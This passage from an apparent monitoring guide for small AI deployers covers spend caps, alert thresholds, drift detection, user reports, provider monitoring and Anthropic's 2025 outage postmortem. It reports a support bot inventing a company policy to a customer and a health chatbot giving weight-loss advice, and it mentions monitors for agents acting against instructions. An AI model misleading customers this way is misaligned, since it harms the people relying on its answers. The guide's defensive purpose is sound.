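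Some users report longer delays. *Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed* reports that a research agent ran in a loop for days and that the cap acted four days late, which the ten-minute delay cannot explain. *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026) reports charges of €1,006.55 against a €600 limit. The ten-minute delay could account for that overrun, since a thief spending €69 a minute would cause it in six minutes. Google's billing documentation, in a June copy kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026), warns that agents and batch jobs can keep spending after prepaid credit runs out.

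A cap can also miss a type of charge. *Sudden Cost Spike with gemini-3-flash-preview Despite Decreased Usage (April 2026)* (2026) reports that a cap missed €290 of web searches made by the model. A cap can also stop service too early. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED "monthly spending cap exceeded" despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a customer reports losing access after spending only ¥9,089. These are complaints on a support forum, several from people seeking refunds, so they cannot show how often caps fail. They are still a good reason to set a cap somewhat below the largest bill the firm could pay.

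Restoring service after a spending cap has cut it off can remove the cap's protection. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that a cap the customer lifts manually will not take effect again that month unless the customer also increases its amount. A firm that lifts the cap early in the month without increasing the amount could have no cap in place if the same thief returns later that month.

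### Limits at OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS) resells models from Anthropic and other companies through its Bedrock service. This table compares the hard limits customers can set, according to the three companies' own documents.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The organization or one project, per month | The organization or one workspace, per month | One project, per month, from $20 |
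| At the limit | Requests fail | Requests fail | Everything in the project stops |
| Overrun | Spending can slightly exceed the limit | No figure given | AWS says costs will stay within the limit |
| How service resumes | Customer raises the limit, or the next month begins | Customer raises the limit, or the next month begins | Customer raises the limit |

OpenAI does not block requests when a firm reaches its monthly budget unless the firm has turned on enforcement. Blocked requests return error code 429, which software often treats as a sign of temporary overload, so it retries the request. The firm's software should check the more specific code that comes with the 429 and show customers another way to get help.

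Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers, and customers can set lower ones. The limit on a firm's default workspace may not count some usage, such as certain agent sessions, so a small firm should set the limit for the whole organization. Each minute, a customer's usage can also exceed its recent peak by only a fixed amount. This would slow a sudden attack, but the limit rises with usage, and batch jobs are exempt.

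AWS is the hardest of the three for a small deployer. Only a limited number of customers can use its new spend limit, which AWS designed mainly for experiments. When a project reaches the limit, AWS stops its databases and websites along with the model, and deletes the project's data if the customer does nothing for 90 days. Other customers can use AWS Budgets, which sends alerts based on cost data that AWS usually updates every eight to 12 hours. At €69 a minute, a customer would spend between €33,000 and €50,000 between updates.

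AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs* provides code that blocks access to the model when a budget runs out, but the code acts on the same late data. Its advice on testing applies to any provider. It recommends setting a limit of about $1 on a test project, using the model a little, and checking that the requests fail. Testing can also reveal a gap in coverage. The Register's *Bedrock and a hard place* describes a customer who got a $30,000 bill for Claude because AWS's anomaly detection did not cover it. AWS (2026) extended the detection to such models in August.

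### Limits and thresholds for the example firm

The example firm spends about two cents per conversation, or $10 a day and $300 a month. A hard limit of $450 at the provider leaves room for one day with ten times the usual traffic, which would bring the month to about $390. If a thief took the key, the firm could lose $450 plus whatever the thief spent during the delay, or roughly $1,100 to $2,000 at the rates in the cases above. Lowering the limit to $350 would save only $100 of that and shut off the assistant in a busy month.

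The firm can also write a daily limit of $30 into its own software. This limit acts within seconds and stops a crawler like Yue's or a loop in the assistant's tools. As Lúcio points out, a limit inside an app does nothing against a stolen key, because the thief calls the provider directly. The firm therefore needs both limits.

Six measurements are worth checking automatically. The thresholds below are starting points, to be adjusted after a month of real data. They assume five replies per conversation, about ten refused or blocked conversations a day, and five refunds a day.

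| Signal | Failure it can catch | Starting threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend per hour | Stolen key, runaway loop | $5, or 12 times the average | Disable the key unless someone can explain the cost |
| Error rate | Outage, expired key, faulty update | 10 failed replies in an hour | Check the provider's status page and undo any change made that day |
| Latency (time to reply) | Overloaded provider, stuck document search | Three test questions in a row take over 30 seconds | Show customers a contact form |
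| Requests per user | Crawler, or someone using the assistant as a free model | 50 messages in an hour | Software blocks that user for an hour |
| Refusal or filter rate | Faulty filter, overcautious prompt | 25 conversations in a day, or none | Read ten of them the next morning |
| Tool actions | Repeated or excessive refunds | 15 refunds in a day, or any refund above $100 | Software holds refunds until a person approves them |

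Spending figures must come from the provider, since the firm's log contains only its own requests. Comparing the provider's request count with the log is an easy way to check for a stolen key. If the provider counted 10,000 requests yesterday and the log has 2,500, someone else is probably using the key.

The error threshold is a count because percentages vary widely when traffic is low. An outage at night can still go undetected, because there may be no customers to receive an error. The firm can have its software send the assistant a test question every 15 minutes, for about 38 cents a day, and send an alert if two in a row fail. It can also use these questions to measure latency.

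Blocking by user also has weaknesses, because customers in the same office may share an internet address and a determined attacker can use many addresses. None of the six signals would have caught the kettle error, since that reply arrived on time, cost the usual amount and triggered no filter.

### Alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to ignore alerts after too many have turned out not to matter. To prevent it, site reliability engineering, a discipline first developed at Google for running online services, requires every alert to call for an action. If the recipient would only glance at a chart and carry on, the measurement belongs in the weekly review.

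Small changes in a threshold can decide whether an alert is bearable. The example firm's assistant gives about 104 replies an hour. Suppose 1 percent fail for harmless reasons, such as a dropped connection. That is λ = 1.04 failures an hour on average. If the failures are independent, the chance of *k* or more in an hour is

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!).

Over the 168 hours in a week, this gives:

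| Failures needed to trigger the alert | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 3 | About 15 a week |
| 5 | About 3 a month |
| 10 | Almost none |

At ten minutes each, 15 false alarms a week would take two and a half hours, more than the firm's whole allowance for monitoring. With a threshold of ten, a fault that broke 5 percent of replies would take about a day to trigger the alert, which the firm can probably accept. In practice, failures tend to come in bursts, so the firm would probably get somewhat more false alarms than the table shows. The same trade-off applies to alerts based on a judge model's flags.

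Some alert fatigue comes from alerts the provider sets. Google Cloud emails administrators when spending reaches 50, 80 and 100 percent of a cap, and customers cannot change those levels. With a $450 cap, the example firm would pass 50 percent on about the 23rd of every normal month. That email calls for no action, and after a few months nobody will read it. A normal month ends at 67 percent, so the 80 percent email means spending is unusually high. The firm could use a mail rule to file away the 50 percent email and forward the 80 percent email to two people's phones.

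### Drift detection

*Drift* is a gradual or sudden change in what users ask or what the system replies. Statistical drift detection compares a recent sample with an older one and tests whether the difference is too large to be due to chance. For text, the software first turns each message into numbers, such as its length or an *embedding* (a list of numbers that represents its meaning).

At low volume, the test can detect only large changes. Suppose a fault affects a share *p* of conversations and moves some measured number by *d* standard deviations in those conversations. The average over all conversations then moves by only *p* × *d*. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each sample needs about

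*n* = 15.7 / (*p* × *d*)²

conversations. With *d* = 1, which is a large change, the example firm would need:

| Share of conversations affected | Conversations in each sample | Time to collect one sample |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 400 | Less than a day |
| 5% | About 6,300 | 13 days |
| 1% | About 157,000 | 10 months |
| 0.44% (the kettle error) | About 810,000 | More than 4 years |

The kettle error would have been even harder to detect, because changing "30 days" to "60 days" barely alters the length or general meaning of a reply. A provider with a million conversations a day could collect the largest of these samples in less than 24 hours, so a method that works for that provider may be useless to a small deployer.

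Measuring more things creates more false alarms. If the firm tested 20 numbers every week, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, it would get one a week on average. A stricter test would reduce false alarms but need even larger samples. Many of the genuine changes would not be faults either, such as customers asking about gift returns in January and garden furniture in May.

Drift detection can still reveal a change that affects most conversations, such as replies that suddenly become half as long or switch to another language. A monthly chart of reply length and language would show that without a statistical test. The weekly fixed test is more sensitive to changes in the provider's model because it uses the same questions each time, so its results don't vary with what customers ask.

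## Reports from users, staff and outsiders

A customer's complaint revealed the kettle error, which no alert had caught. Such reports cost little to collect and can describe faults that no chart shows. But many people never report it when an assistant fails them, and a firm can lose the reports it does receive.

### Complaints, misuse reports and security notices

Three kinds of report reach a small deployer, and each needs a different route:

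| | Complaint about an output | Report of misuse | Security notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical sender | A customer | Someone who may never have used the product | A researcher or a curious stranger |
| Example | "Your assistant promised me 60 days" | "Someone is using your homework helper to threaten me" | "Anyone with a free account can read your chat logs" |
| How to send it | A button in the chat that attaches the conversation | A public form that needs no login | A security address on the website |
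| What the reader must be able to do | Recognize a wrong answer | Search the log and block a user | Change who can open the database |
| First reply | Next working day | Same day if anyone is in danger | Same day |

The button matters because customers' accounts can be incomplete or wrong. Pye (2026), in *‘Please complain in your own words’ rather than relying on AI*, reports that family doctors in England have begun asking patients not to use chatbots to write their complaints. The drafts sometimes include invented details or laws that don't apply, so staff have to call the patient to find out what happened. If the button sends the conversation identifier with the complaint, the firm can read what the assistant told the customer. Customers who complain by phone or email can give the date and roughly what they asked.

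A person who receives threatening messages has no conversation to attach, but can paste the messages into the form. The firm can then search its log for the same words. The firm should tell the person what it did about the misuse without revealing anything else the user typed.

Many firms use a short text file named security.txt to tell researchers where to report security flaws. It sits where researchers know to look on a website and gives a contact address and an expiry date. Some of the messages will be vague warnings followed by a request for money. The firm can ask for the exact steps that reproduce the flaw and try them. Acting on a report can fix a flaw quickly, and Codeway reportedly closed the hole in its chat app within hours of one researcher's message.

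Each reporting route also needs a named person to read the reports, and a deputy. In a firm of three, a shared mailbox may go unread because each person assumes another has checked it.

### How three failures came to light

Cursor is a code editor made by the startup Anysphere. In April 2025, a developer found that logging in on one computer ended the session on another, and wrote to customer support. A reply signed "Sam" said that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek. There was no such policy, and Sam was an AI model. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which reprints a report from The Register, attributes the logouts to a bug that appeared on slow connections.

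The developer believed the reply and complained about the policy on Reddit, where other users took the post as confirmation and began canceling their subscriptions. Moderators locked the discussion and removed the post. The company denied the policy three hours later, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Another AI bot causes a mess after inventing a company policy* (2025), though it is unclear from the article whether that means three hours after the post or after its removal. By then the story was spreading. In *A customer support AI went rogue*, Goldman (2025) writes that cofounder Michael Truell's apology seemed "too little, too late". Anysphere refunded the developer and began labeling AI replies to support emails.

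A few hours is fast for a silent failure, but Cursor's customers are programmers who discuss the product in public, an audience that a kettle shop doesn't have. Cursor could also have found the bug earlier, when the developer first wrote to support, but the assistant answered that message and explained the bug away. Complaints about an assistant should therefore go to a person by a route the assistant doesn't handle.

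An older case involved people at much greater risk. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa. Researchers had written its answers in advance, but the company that ran it later added generative AI. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had lived with an eating disorder, tried Tessa and received advice on cutting calories and losing weight. Maxwell described this on Instagram. NEDA at first disputed the account, but took the bot down about a day later, after seeing screenshots. Maxwell knew from experience why the advice was dangerous, but someone who was still ill might have welcomed it.

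The most recent case concerns Emma, an AI receptionist that answers the phone at some GP surgeries in England. Each surgery is an independent business that buys Emma from QuantumLoopAI. The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* describes a woman in South Yorkshire whose speech was fragmented after a stroke. Emma could not understand her and asked her not to use speakerphone, which she needed because she could hold the phone with only one hand. She moved to another practice, and the surgery later withdrew the system. Corbeels (2026), in *AI Receptionist Risks for Small Businesses*, links the story to a BBC report and adds that she was 71 and had tried five times to book an appointment. Neither account dates her calls, so they do not show how long the surgery took to learn of the problem.

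Emma also failed other patients. Healthwatch Rotherham, a local patient watchdog, found that the system worked poorly for people with regional accents and speech impediments. Landymore (2026), in *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor*, quotes a patient who gave up on booking an appointment and said, "I could never get it to understand me". The watchdog learned of these failures partly by going out to meet community groups, including elderly people and veterans.

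In *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!*, Cellan-Jones describes how receptionists at a west London surgery found faults in Emma, an AI phone assistant, when they read its transcripts to book appointments. A patient named Peter appeared as "Pizza", and some requests were for "medication" with no drug named. Callers also repeatedly told Emma that they didn't want to speak to it. The surgery had consulted other practices and set up a trial phone number before buying the system, but decided to end the contract after using it with real patients. Staff who handle an assistant's output see many of its mistakes, so they should have the same report button as customers.

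### Reports and ratings

A *rating* is a score, such as a thumbs-up or three stars out of five, that measures whether someone liked an answer. A report is a claim that something in particular went wrong. People can like a false answer. The customer with the kettle might well have given the assistant a thumbs-up on 14 September, because the reply was quick, clear and generous. A correct answer, such as the refusal of a late refund, may get a thumbs-down.

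Rare faults also barely change averages. The expired refund page reached 0.44 percent of the example firm's conversations, so even if every affected customer had been dissatisfied, the share of satisfied customers would have fallen by less than half a percentage point.

QuantumLoopAI says that more than 90 percent of callers have noticed better service, according to Tech Times UK's *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (2026). Both that claim and everything Healthwatch Rotherham heard could be true. The west London surgery takes 350 to 400 calls a day, and 10 percent of those would be 35 to 40 callers a day who noticed no improvement. The 90 percent figure may also leave out people who hung up before anyone could ask them.

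Reports have the opposite bias. Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), which covers Emma and similar systems across South Yorkshire, warns that people tend to get in touch when something has gone wrong. It also found patients, especially younger ones, who much preferred the new system. A firm can't estimate its fault rate from ratings or reports, so it needs to read a random sample of conversations. Thumbs-down ratings are still a reasonable way to choose some of the conversations for a targeted sample.

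### Whether users will tell the firm

A firm with no time for monitoring may assume that users will tell it when something goes wrong. For that to work, users have to notice the fault, know where to report it and take the trouble, and then someone has to read what they send. Different failures break this chain in different places:

| Failure | Where the chain is likely to break |
|---|---|
| A confident but false refund period | The customer doesn't notice until the firm refuses the refund |
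| Dangerous advice to someone in crisis | The person trusts it, or is in no state to report it |
| A customer's address shown to a stranger | The customer never learns of it, and the stranger may not bother |
| Threats written with the product | The victim doesn't know which product to complain about |
| A caller the assistant can't understand | The caller hangs up |
| A conversation store open to the public | The person who finds it writes to an address that nobody reads |

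Even people who notice that something is wrong may misidentify it. The Cursor developer believed the false answer and complained that the policy was unreasonable. Likewise, a customer misled by the example firm's assistant may dispute a refund without mentioning the assistant. The person who handles refunds should ask where the customer got the figure.

The people a system serves worst can also find it hardest to learn where to report problems. Surgeries that use an AI receptionist can keep a list of patients' phone numbers so that calls from those numbers always go straight to a person. Healthwatch Doncaster found that almost no patients knew about the list, and that at some surgeries they could ask to join it only by email or an online form. Patients at those surgeries who can't use the AI receptionist therefore have to use another digital system to avoid it. A small deployer can prevent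 this problem by showing a phone number or postal address beside the chat window.

Many people who know where to report a fault still won't do it. Rao and colleagues at NIST list how to reduce the burden on users among the open questions in monitoring. *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 3,566 customers, carried out in February and March 2026, in which only 27 percent said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. This figure doesn't measure willingness to complain, and what customers say in a survey can differ from what they do. Still, if most disappointed customers don't come back to the chat, the firm should make it easy to report a fault before they leave.

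Call and complaint figures also miss people who give up or leave. Healthwatch Doncaster describes a patient in serious pain whom the system could not understand. It told her to go to the emergency department, and she hung up in tears. The surgery recorded the call as answered. Patients who changed surgeries did not appear in the complaint figures, and almost nobody counted the callers who gave up.

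A firm can find some of these unreported problems through its other contact channels. In South Yorkshire, phone calls fell while the front desks got busier. The example firm could count how many customers email or call within a day of using the assistant. Some will have new questions, but a sudden rise is a reason to read their conversations with the assistant.

Someone has to read the reports. Most of MrBruh's warnings about open databases had not led to a repair a month later. Healthwatch Doncaster estimates that reading an AI receptionist's output, requesting changes and checking that they worked is a full-time job, and says the surgeries where the system worked well had someone doing this. A support assistant for kettles needs less attention than a surgery's phone line. But an organization with only two hours a week should not run a product that needs a full-time reader unless it can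 find someone to do that work.

### How many reports are enough

The example firm can estimate how often its customers report faults. Whenever it finds a fault, it can search the log for everyone affected and count how many complained. In the kettle case, it found 140 affected conversations and had received one complaint, or 0.7 percent. Some of the other customers may never have wanted to return anything, and others may not yet have tried, so one case gives only a rough estimate.

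The firm reads a random sample of 50 of its 3,500 weekly conversations, so each faulty conversation has a 1.4 percent chance of being read. If more than 1.4 percent of affected customers report a fault promptly, reports will on average reveal it sooner than random reading, however rare the fault is.

Take the fault from earlier that affects 0.1 percent of conversations, or 3.5 a week:

| How the firm finds it | Chance that one faulty conversation reveals it | Average wait |
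|---|---|---|
| Reports, at the kettle rate | 0.7% | About 40 weeks |
| Reading 50 random conversations a week | 1.4% | About 20 weeks |
| Reports, if one customer in ten complains | 10% | About 3 weeks |

A more convenient button could therefore do more to catch a rare, obvious fault, such as a canceled order, than several extra hours of reading. It would help little with faults that customers can't recognize, so the firm needs both the button and the reading.

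### Triage for a team of three

*Triage* means sorting reports by urgency before investigating them. Three levels are enough for a small team:

| Level | What it covers | Deadline | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Danger to a person, or private data visible to others | Same day, including weekends | Stop the affected feature, then look for the cause |
| 2 | Lost money, a false promise or a wrong action by a tool | Next working day | Put it right for the customer, then search for others affected |
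| 3 | An annoying but harmless fault | The weekly review | Add it to the count |

A report's level should depend on the worst harm that could plausibly follow, not on how angry the message is or how many people have sent one. An angry complaint about a clumsy greeting is level 3, while a polite note that the assistant gave out a stranger's address is level 1. One such note is enough to act on, because if it is mistaken, the firm loses only a few hours of service.

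The same-day rule is hard to keep when nobody works on Sundays, so the report form can include a box for "someone may be in danger" that texts two people. Some customers will tick it to get a faster answer about a delivery, but two such messages a week, at five minutes each to check, would be manageable. The form should also show emergency and crisis numbers as soon as someone ticks the box, because a person in crisis can't wait for the firm to reply.

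Most reports need no extra time. If ten arrive in a week, the reader can count the reported conversations towards the 30 targeted ones in the weekly sample. Level 1 and level 2 cases will take longer, as the kettle case did, and the firm has to find extra time for them.

Each level 1 or level 2 case should also leave a one-page *incident note*. For the kettle, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
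|---|---|
| What happened | The assistant promised refunds within 60 days instead of 30 |
| Level | 2 |
| Started | 1 September 2026 |
| Noticed | 2 November 2026, after 62 days |
| Who noticed | A customer, after the firm refused a refund |
| People affected | Up to 140 conversations |
| Cause | A help page for an expired promotion |
| Repair | Removed the page; honored the 60 days for customers who had received the promise |
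| New check | A refund question in the fixed test set, and a rule that flags any period other than 30 days |
| Owner | The person who maintains the help pages |

The note records how long the fault went unnoticed and who noticed it, the two details Wu wants in every incident report. After a year of notes, the firm can see which of its practices find faults. If customers found every serious fault, the firm's reading and tests need to change.

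### Passing reports on

Apart from any legal duty to report, a firm can voluntarily report problems to the companies that supply its product. A report to the model provider is worthwhile when the model seems to be at fault, for example if it gave dangerous advice despite clear instructions, or contradicted a correct help page in repeated trials. The provider will need the time, the model version, the request identifier and the shortest input that reproduces the problem, with personal details removed. The kettle error would not be worth reporting to the provider, because the model repeated the page accurately.

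A firm that bought a finished assistant has more reason to report faults, because only the vendor can make many of the repairs. The firm can fix some problems itself. Healthwatch Doncaster found that many of the problems patients blamed on the AI receptionist came from settings the surgery could change, such as how many times a caller had to ask for a person. Asking the vendor which settings exist can therefore avoid an unnecessary repair request.

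Public databases are harder for a small firm to contribute to. The AI Incident Database normally accepts only incidents already reported elsewhere, except for "variants", which have the same causes, harms and AI system as a known case. Its entry on the Cursor case, *Incident 1039*, draws on three press reports and gives the date as 19 April 2025, the day Goldman's article came out and several days after the first complaints. The example firm's kettle error would probably not qualify for the database as it stands, and it would not appear in the OECD's news-based monitor either. The firm could publish a short account on its own website and submit the link to the AI Incident Database, whose editors would decide whether to accept it.

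Writing such an account would take perhaps an hour, and admitting the mistake might be embarrassing. The account would not help the firm catch its next failure, so it is not part of the minimum. But the firm relies on other organizations' published failures to decide what is foreseeable. An account of the expired page and the check that now catches it would be more useful to another small deployer than most of the press reports in the databases.

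## What the model provider watches and what the law leaves to the deployer

A small deployer might leave monitoring to its model provider, as a café owner leaves testing the tap water to the water company. The provider made the most complicated part of the product, and every question and reply passes through its computers. It employs specialists and spreads their cost over thousands of customers, while the example firm has two hours a week. If the provider sees the traffic, can recognize failures in it and is responsible for them, a small firm that monitors its own assistant is mostly repeating work that others do better.

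### What reaches the provider and what it keeps

The provider has to process every message, but how much it keeps depends on the customer's settings. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for almost all use of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. The logs can include questions, replies and the results of automatic classifiers, and OpenAI normally keeps them for up to 30 days. Two settings, Modified Abuse Monitoring and Zero Data Retention, keep customers' text out of these logs. A customer needs OpenAI's approval for either one and then takes on more of the monitoring, because it becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies.

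Zero retention also limits what automatic checks can find. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the existing safety systems for these accounts judge each interaction separately. They could miss someone who spreads a dangerous project over 20 innocent-looking questions. In August 2026 OpenAI was testing a system that lets software look for patterns across interactions without showing the text to staff.

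By contrast, Anthropic does not keep the text of API conversations by default, according to its *API and data retention*, but it requires 30-day data retention for its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2. A firm that has told customers no outside company stores their messages could break that promise by upgrading to one of these models. Even under a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

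A firm can also rent Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or a version that Google manages. The cloud company then handles the data, and any text kept for the newest models stays in the cloud company's environment. A deployer that buys this way should ask the cloud company who, if anyone, looks for misuse.

Some features create another copy of the conversations. OpenAI's conversations feature stores them until the customer deletes them. If the example firm used it and deleted only its own copy after 90 days, OpenAI would still have the other copy.

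Even with full retention, the provider sees only what the firm's software sends. It does not see the help page the search failed to find, the customer's phone call or the refund a clerk refuses seven weeks later. If the assistant asks to cancel an order, the provider sees the request and the result but cannot check whether the order belonged to the right customer.

### Abuse and wrong answers

Providers mainly look for abuse. Since the release of GPT-5, OpenAI has sorted requests by risk, and it may block users whose activity in biology or chemistry looks dangerous. For some models, it runs similar checks for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* lists detection models among the company's safety features.

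None of this would have caught the kettle error. The reply, "You can return it within 60 days for a full refund", didn't break any usage policy. It also matched the help page, and the provider, like a judge model, had no current refund policy to check it against. If the firm had put that policy in the prompt, the assistant might have given the correct answer.

OpenAI also offers a moderation tool that checks text for harmful content such as threats or self-harm. The deployer has to send it the text and decide what to do with the result. The tool would flag very little in conversations about kettles, but a homework helper used by teenagers could show a crisis number and alert a person when the tool flags a message.

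The closest thing to a check on product failures is a service for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes software that reviews whether an agent is following the user's instructions when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The software can stop some conversations and alert the developer. For the example firm, this could reveal that an assistant had started canceling orders without being asked.

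The service does not cover requests made through Chat Completions, an older interface. On some other requests, it can send an alert but cannot stop the conversation. OpenAI warns that the service can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and that an action may be complete before the check finishes. The firm still needs a person to approve large refunds.

A firm receives the provider's alerts only if it has set up a way to receive them. An alert contains a broad category, such as OpenAI's "potentially unintended data access", and the identifiers of the request and the response. The firm then has to find the conversation in its own log, so the provider's response identifier is a useful addition to the minimum record for any assistant that uses tools.

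The table applies the providers' documents and the cases from earlier sections to the main kinds of failure:

| Failure | Would the provider notice? |
|---|---|
| Outage | Usually, if the fault is on its side |
| Wrong answer from an old help page | No |
| Wrong answer from a fault in the model service | Sometimes, but perhaps weeks later |
| Misuse by a user | Sometimes, especially on dangerous subjects |
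| Stolen key | Sometimes, but perhaps after the money has gone |
| The deployer's conversation store open to the public | No |
| Harmful action by a tool | Sometimes, and perhaps too late to stop it |

### How a provider warns or blocks a customer

A provider's monitoring can shut down a small deployer's product. When requests from an organization repeatedly reach a high level of risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it cuts off the organization's access to the model. A firm whose warnings go to a former employee's mailbox may first learn of the problem when its assistant stops working. Provider emails, like customer reports, should therefore go to two people.

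One user can cause this. To prevent it, a deployer can send a *safety identifier*, a fixed code for each end user, with every request. OpenAI can then block that user without affecting the others. In its cybersecurity rules, OpenAI warns that without these codes it may temporarily cut off the whole organization. Anthropic also accepts user codes, but they are optional.

Both companies suggest hashing, and OpenAI suggests using the username or email address as the input. The pseudonymous identifier already in the example firm's log, such as u-7f3a, is a better option because nobody can work out who it refers to without the firm's list. Email addresses are predictable enough that someone could guess one from its hash.

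OpenAI may block a user by mistake, and it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. A chemistry teacher could permanently lose access to a homework helper over a legitimate question, so the firm needs another way to serve such users. For warnings and closures that affect a whole account, OpenAI provides an appeal form that asks for the account's identifiers, an explanation and any steps the firm has taken, but it does not promise to restore the account. A firm that keeps a log could show what the user asked and when the firm blocked them.

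### Safeguards that developers may not get

People who try a model in the provider's own app may assume that a product built on the same model has the same safeguards. A test before the 2026 US midterm elections gives a reason to check that assumption. A consultancy put voters' questions to seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, and McQue (2026) reported the results for the American public broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

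Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9 percent of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

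Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the website. It is still unclear why Claude did badly, but neither explanation helps a deployer, because products built through the developer interface may lack safeguards that Anthropic's own app has if Anthropic is right, and the safeguards made little difference if the nonprofit is right.

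Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes an earlier test that raised the same issue. After that test, Anthropic's Alex Sanderford said that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and that the company hoped to improve the developer version later.

This should matter to a deployer like the town library with a search assistant. If the assistant received 20 questions a day about voting and the 5.9 percent rate applied, it would mislead roughly one person a day. The library could have the assistant refer all such questions to the election office's website, and test through its own product that it does so.

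### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Providers know far more about their own models than about a customer's refund policy, so they should be best at detecting faults of their own. In August and September 2025, Anthropic had three such faults at once, and its customers noticed problems before its tests detected them. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes the faults in detail.

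| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 September, complete by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and errors in code | 2 September |
| Faulty choice of words | 25–26 August | Worse answers from Claude Haiku 3.5, and probably from some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | 4 to 12 September |

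The first fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share peaked at 16 percent two days later. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so a customer could get bad responses throughout a conversation. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message.

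A wrong setting on some of the Google chips that Anthropic uses caused the second fault. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to characters that didn't belong in the reply.

The third fault was much harder to find. To write a reply, the model gives each possible next word a probability, and other software then picks from the most likely ones. The model calculated these probabilities at one level of numerical precision, but the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips, set some later steps to run at another. This mismatch could change which word ranked as most likely, and sometimes the best word was left out of the selection.

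Engineers had added a workaround for a related symptom in December 2024. They removed it the following August, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper bug in a fast but approximate method of finding the most likely words. Because of the bug, the same question could get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

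InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts that users began reporting worse or inconsistent answers from Claude in August and early September, which at first looked like normal variation. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers. In its public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find the bugs.

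Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not reported. The three faults also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. The first fault lasted 30 days before engineers corrected it.

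This is the company's own account, but a company has little reason to falsely claim that its customers found a fault before its tests did. Few faults get such a thorough explanation. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying that it doesn't typically share this level of technical detail.

Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests, run them continuously on the live service and build better tools for investigating complaints. It also added a check for unexpected characters before new software goes live.

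### Whether the example firm would have noticed

If the example firm had been using Sonnet 4 directly from Anthropic, 20 of its 2,500 daily replies (0.8 percent) would have come from the wrong servers. At the peak, about 17 of the 104 replies in an hour would have.

Its fixed test set would probably have missed the early stage. Suppose the firm ran 100 questions five times each, and one misrouted reply in ten was bad enough to fail. At the initial rate, the chance of any failure in the 500 replies would have been 1 − (1 − 0.0008)^500, or 33 percent, and a single failure would have looked like ordinary variation. At the peak rate, the firm could have expected eight failures. Weekly testing is still worthwhile, but it detects large upstream faults much more reliably than small ones.

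The corrupted characters would have been easier to catch. A few lines of code can flag any reply that contains Thai or Chinese characters when the customer wrote in English. The rule would also flag some correct translations, but those are rare at an English-language kettle shop.

The effect of the faults depended heavily on where a deployer rented the model. The wrong-server fault affected at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and almost none on Google's cloud service. The other two faults did not affect these platforms. When the example firm suspects the provider, it can therefore send the same test questions to the model through a second platform. If only one platform gives bad answers, the model itself is probably fine. Before running this test, the firm should check its own list of changes, since a new prompt or help page is a more common cause and easier to fix.

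Public complaints about a model can also mislead a deployer. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its own products, including Claude Code, and found that the API was unaffected. A firm whose assistant used the API would have gained nothing by switching models in response to the complaints.

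One of the three changes was an instruction to keep replies short. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop in performance. Anthropic removed it after four days. A small deployer could easily add a similar line to its own prompt, and has far fewer tests to detect the damage. The other two changes lasted 15 days and 34 days, and Anthropic said users' reports allowed it to identify and fix the problems.

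### Changed and retired models

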